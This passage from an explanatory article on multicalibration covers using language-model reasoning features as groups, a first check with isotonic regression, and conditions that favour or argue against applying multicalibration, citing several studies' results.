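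The reasoning labels do not have to come from a large model. When Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, answered the ten questions, adding its groups to the topics still lowered squared loss on every question set. Replacing the ten questions with simple text features, such as the length of the reasoning and how often it contains words like "perhaps", also lowered squared loss on every set.

### When to run it

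A sensible first step, which Hansen and colleagues recommend, is to run isotonic regression or another ordinary recalibration method and measure the error in each group. This is quick and needs no tuning, whereas trying all the settings they used for a multicalibration algorithm took one to two hours with 100,000 calibration examples. If the remaining group errors are too small to matter, or no larger than chance would produce, we can stop.

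This check is worth doing even when overall accuracy is high. In Ye and Li's simulations, random forests often had lower squared error than linear models but larger biases within groups.

Several conditions favour going further:

- **The base model is fixed and the labelled data is new.** Squared loss then fell on all six tasks in the experiments with small trees.
- **The dataset is large.** Hansen and colleagues found improvements in five of their six experiments on images and text, whereas on the smaller tabular datasets, models that were already well calibrated usually gained little.
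- **The groups contain information that the base predictor lacks.** This was the main source of improvement in the language-model study. Ye and Li found the same when they left the demographic features out of the base model but used them to define the corrections. When the corrections could not use those features either, bias hardly fell.
- **Important groups are hard to list in advance.** MCGrad reduced bias in automatically generated groups, where the other methods achieved little.

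Other conditions speak against it:

- **The only labelled data available is the training data.** Hansen and colleagues tried using the same examples for training and for corrections. On HMDA this worked about as well as holding data out, but on the credit dataset it raised worst-group error by 0.05 to 0.1 for many models.
- **The deployed model will face a different population.** Fedorova and colleagues fitted corrections on PopQA, where 21% of answers were correct, and applied them to MMLU, where 83% were. Squared loss rose from 0.233 to 0.269 with both kinds of groups, and to 0.432 with topics alone.
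- **Ranking matters more than probabilities.** The original procedure made the ranking worse on average in Tax and colleagues' benchmarks.
- **Predictions have to be fast and there are many groups.** With 1,000 groups, the original procedure took about 5 milliseconds per prediction in the same study, compared with about 0.02 milliseconds for MCGrad.
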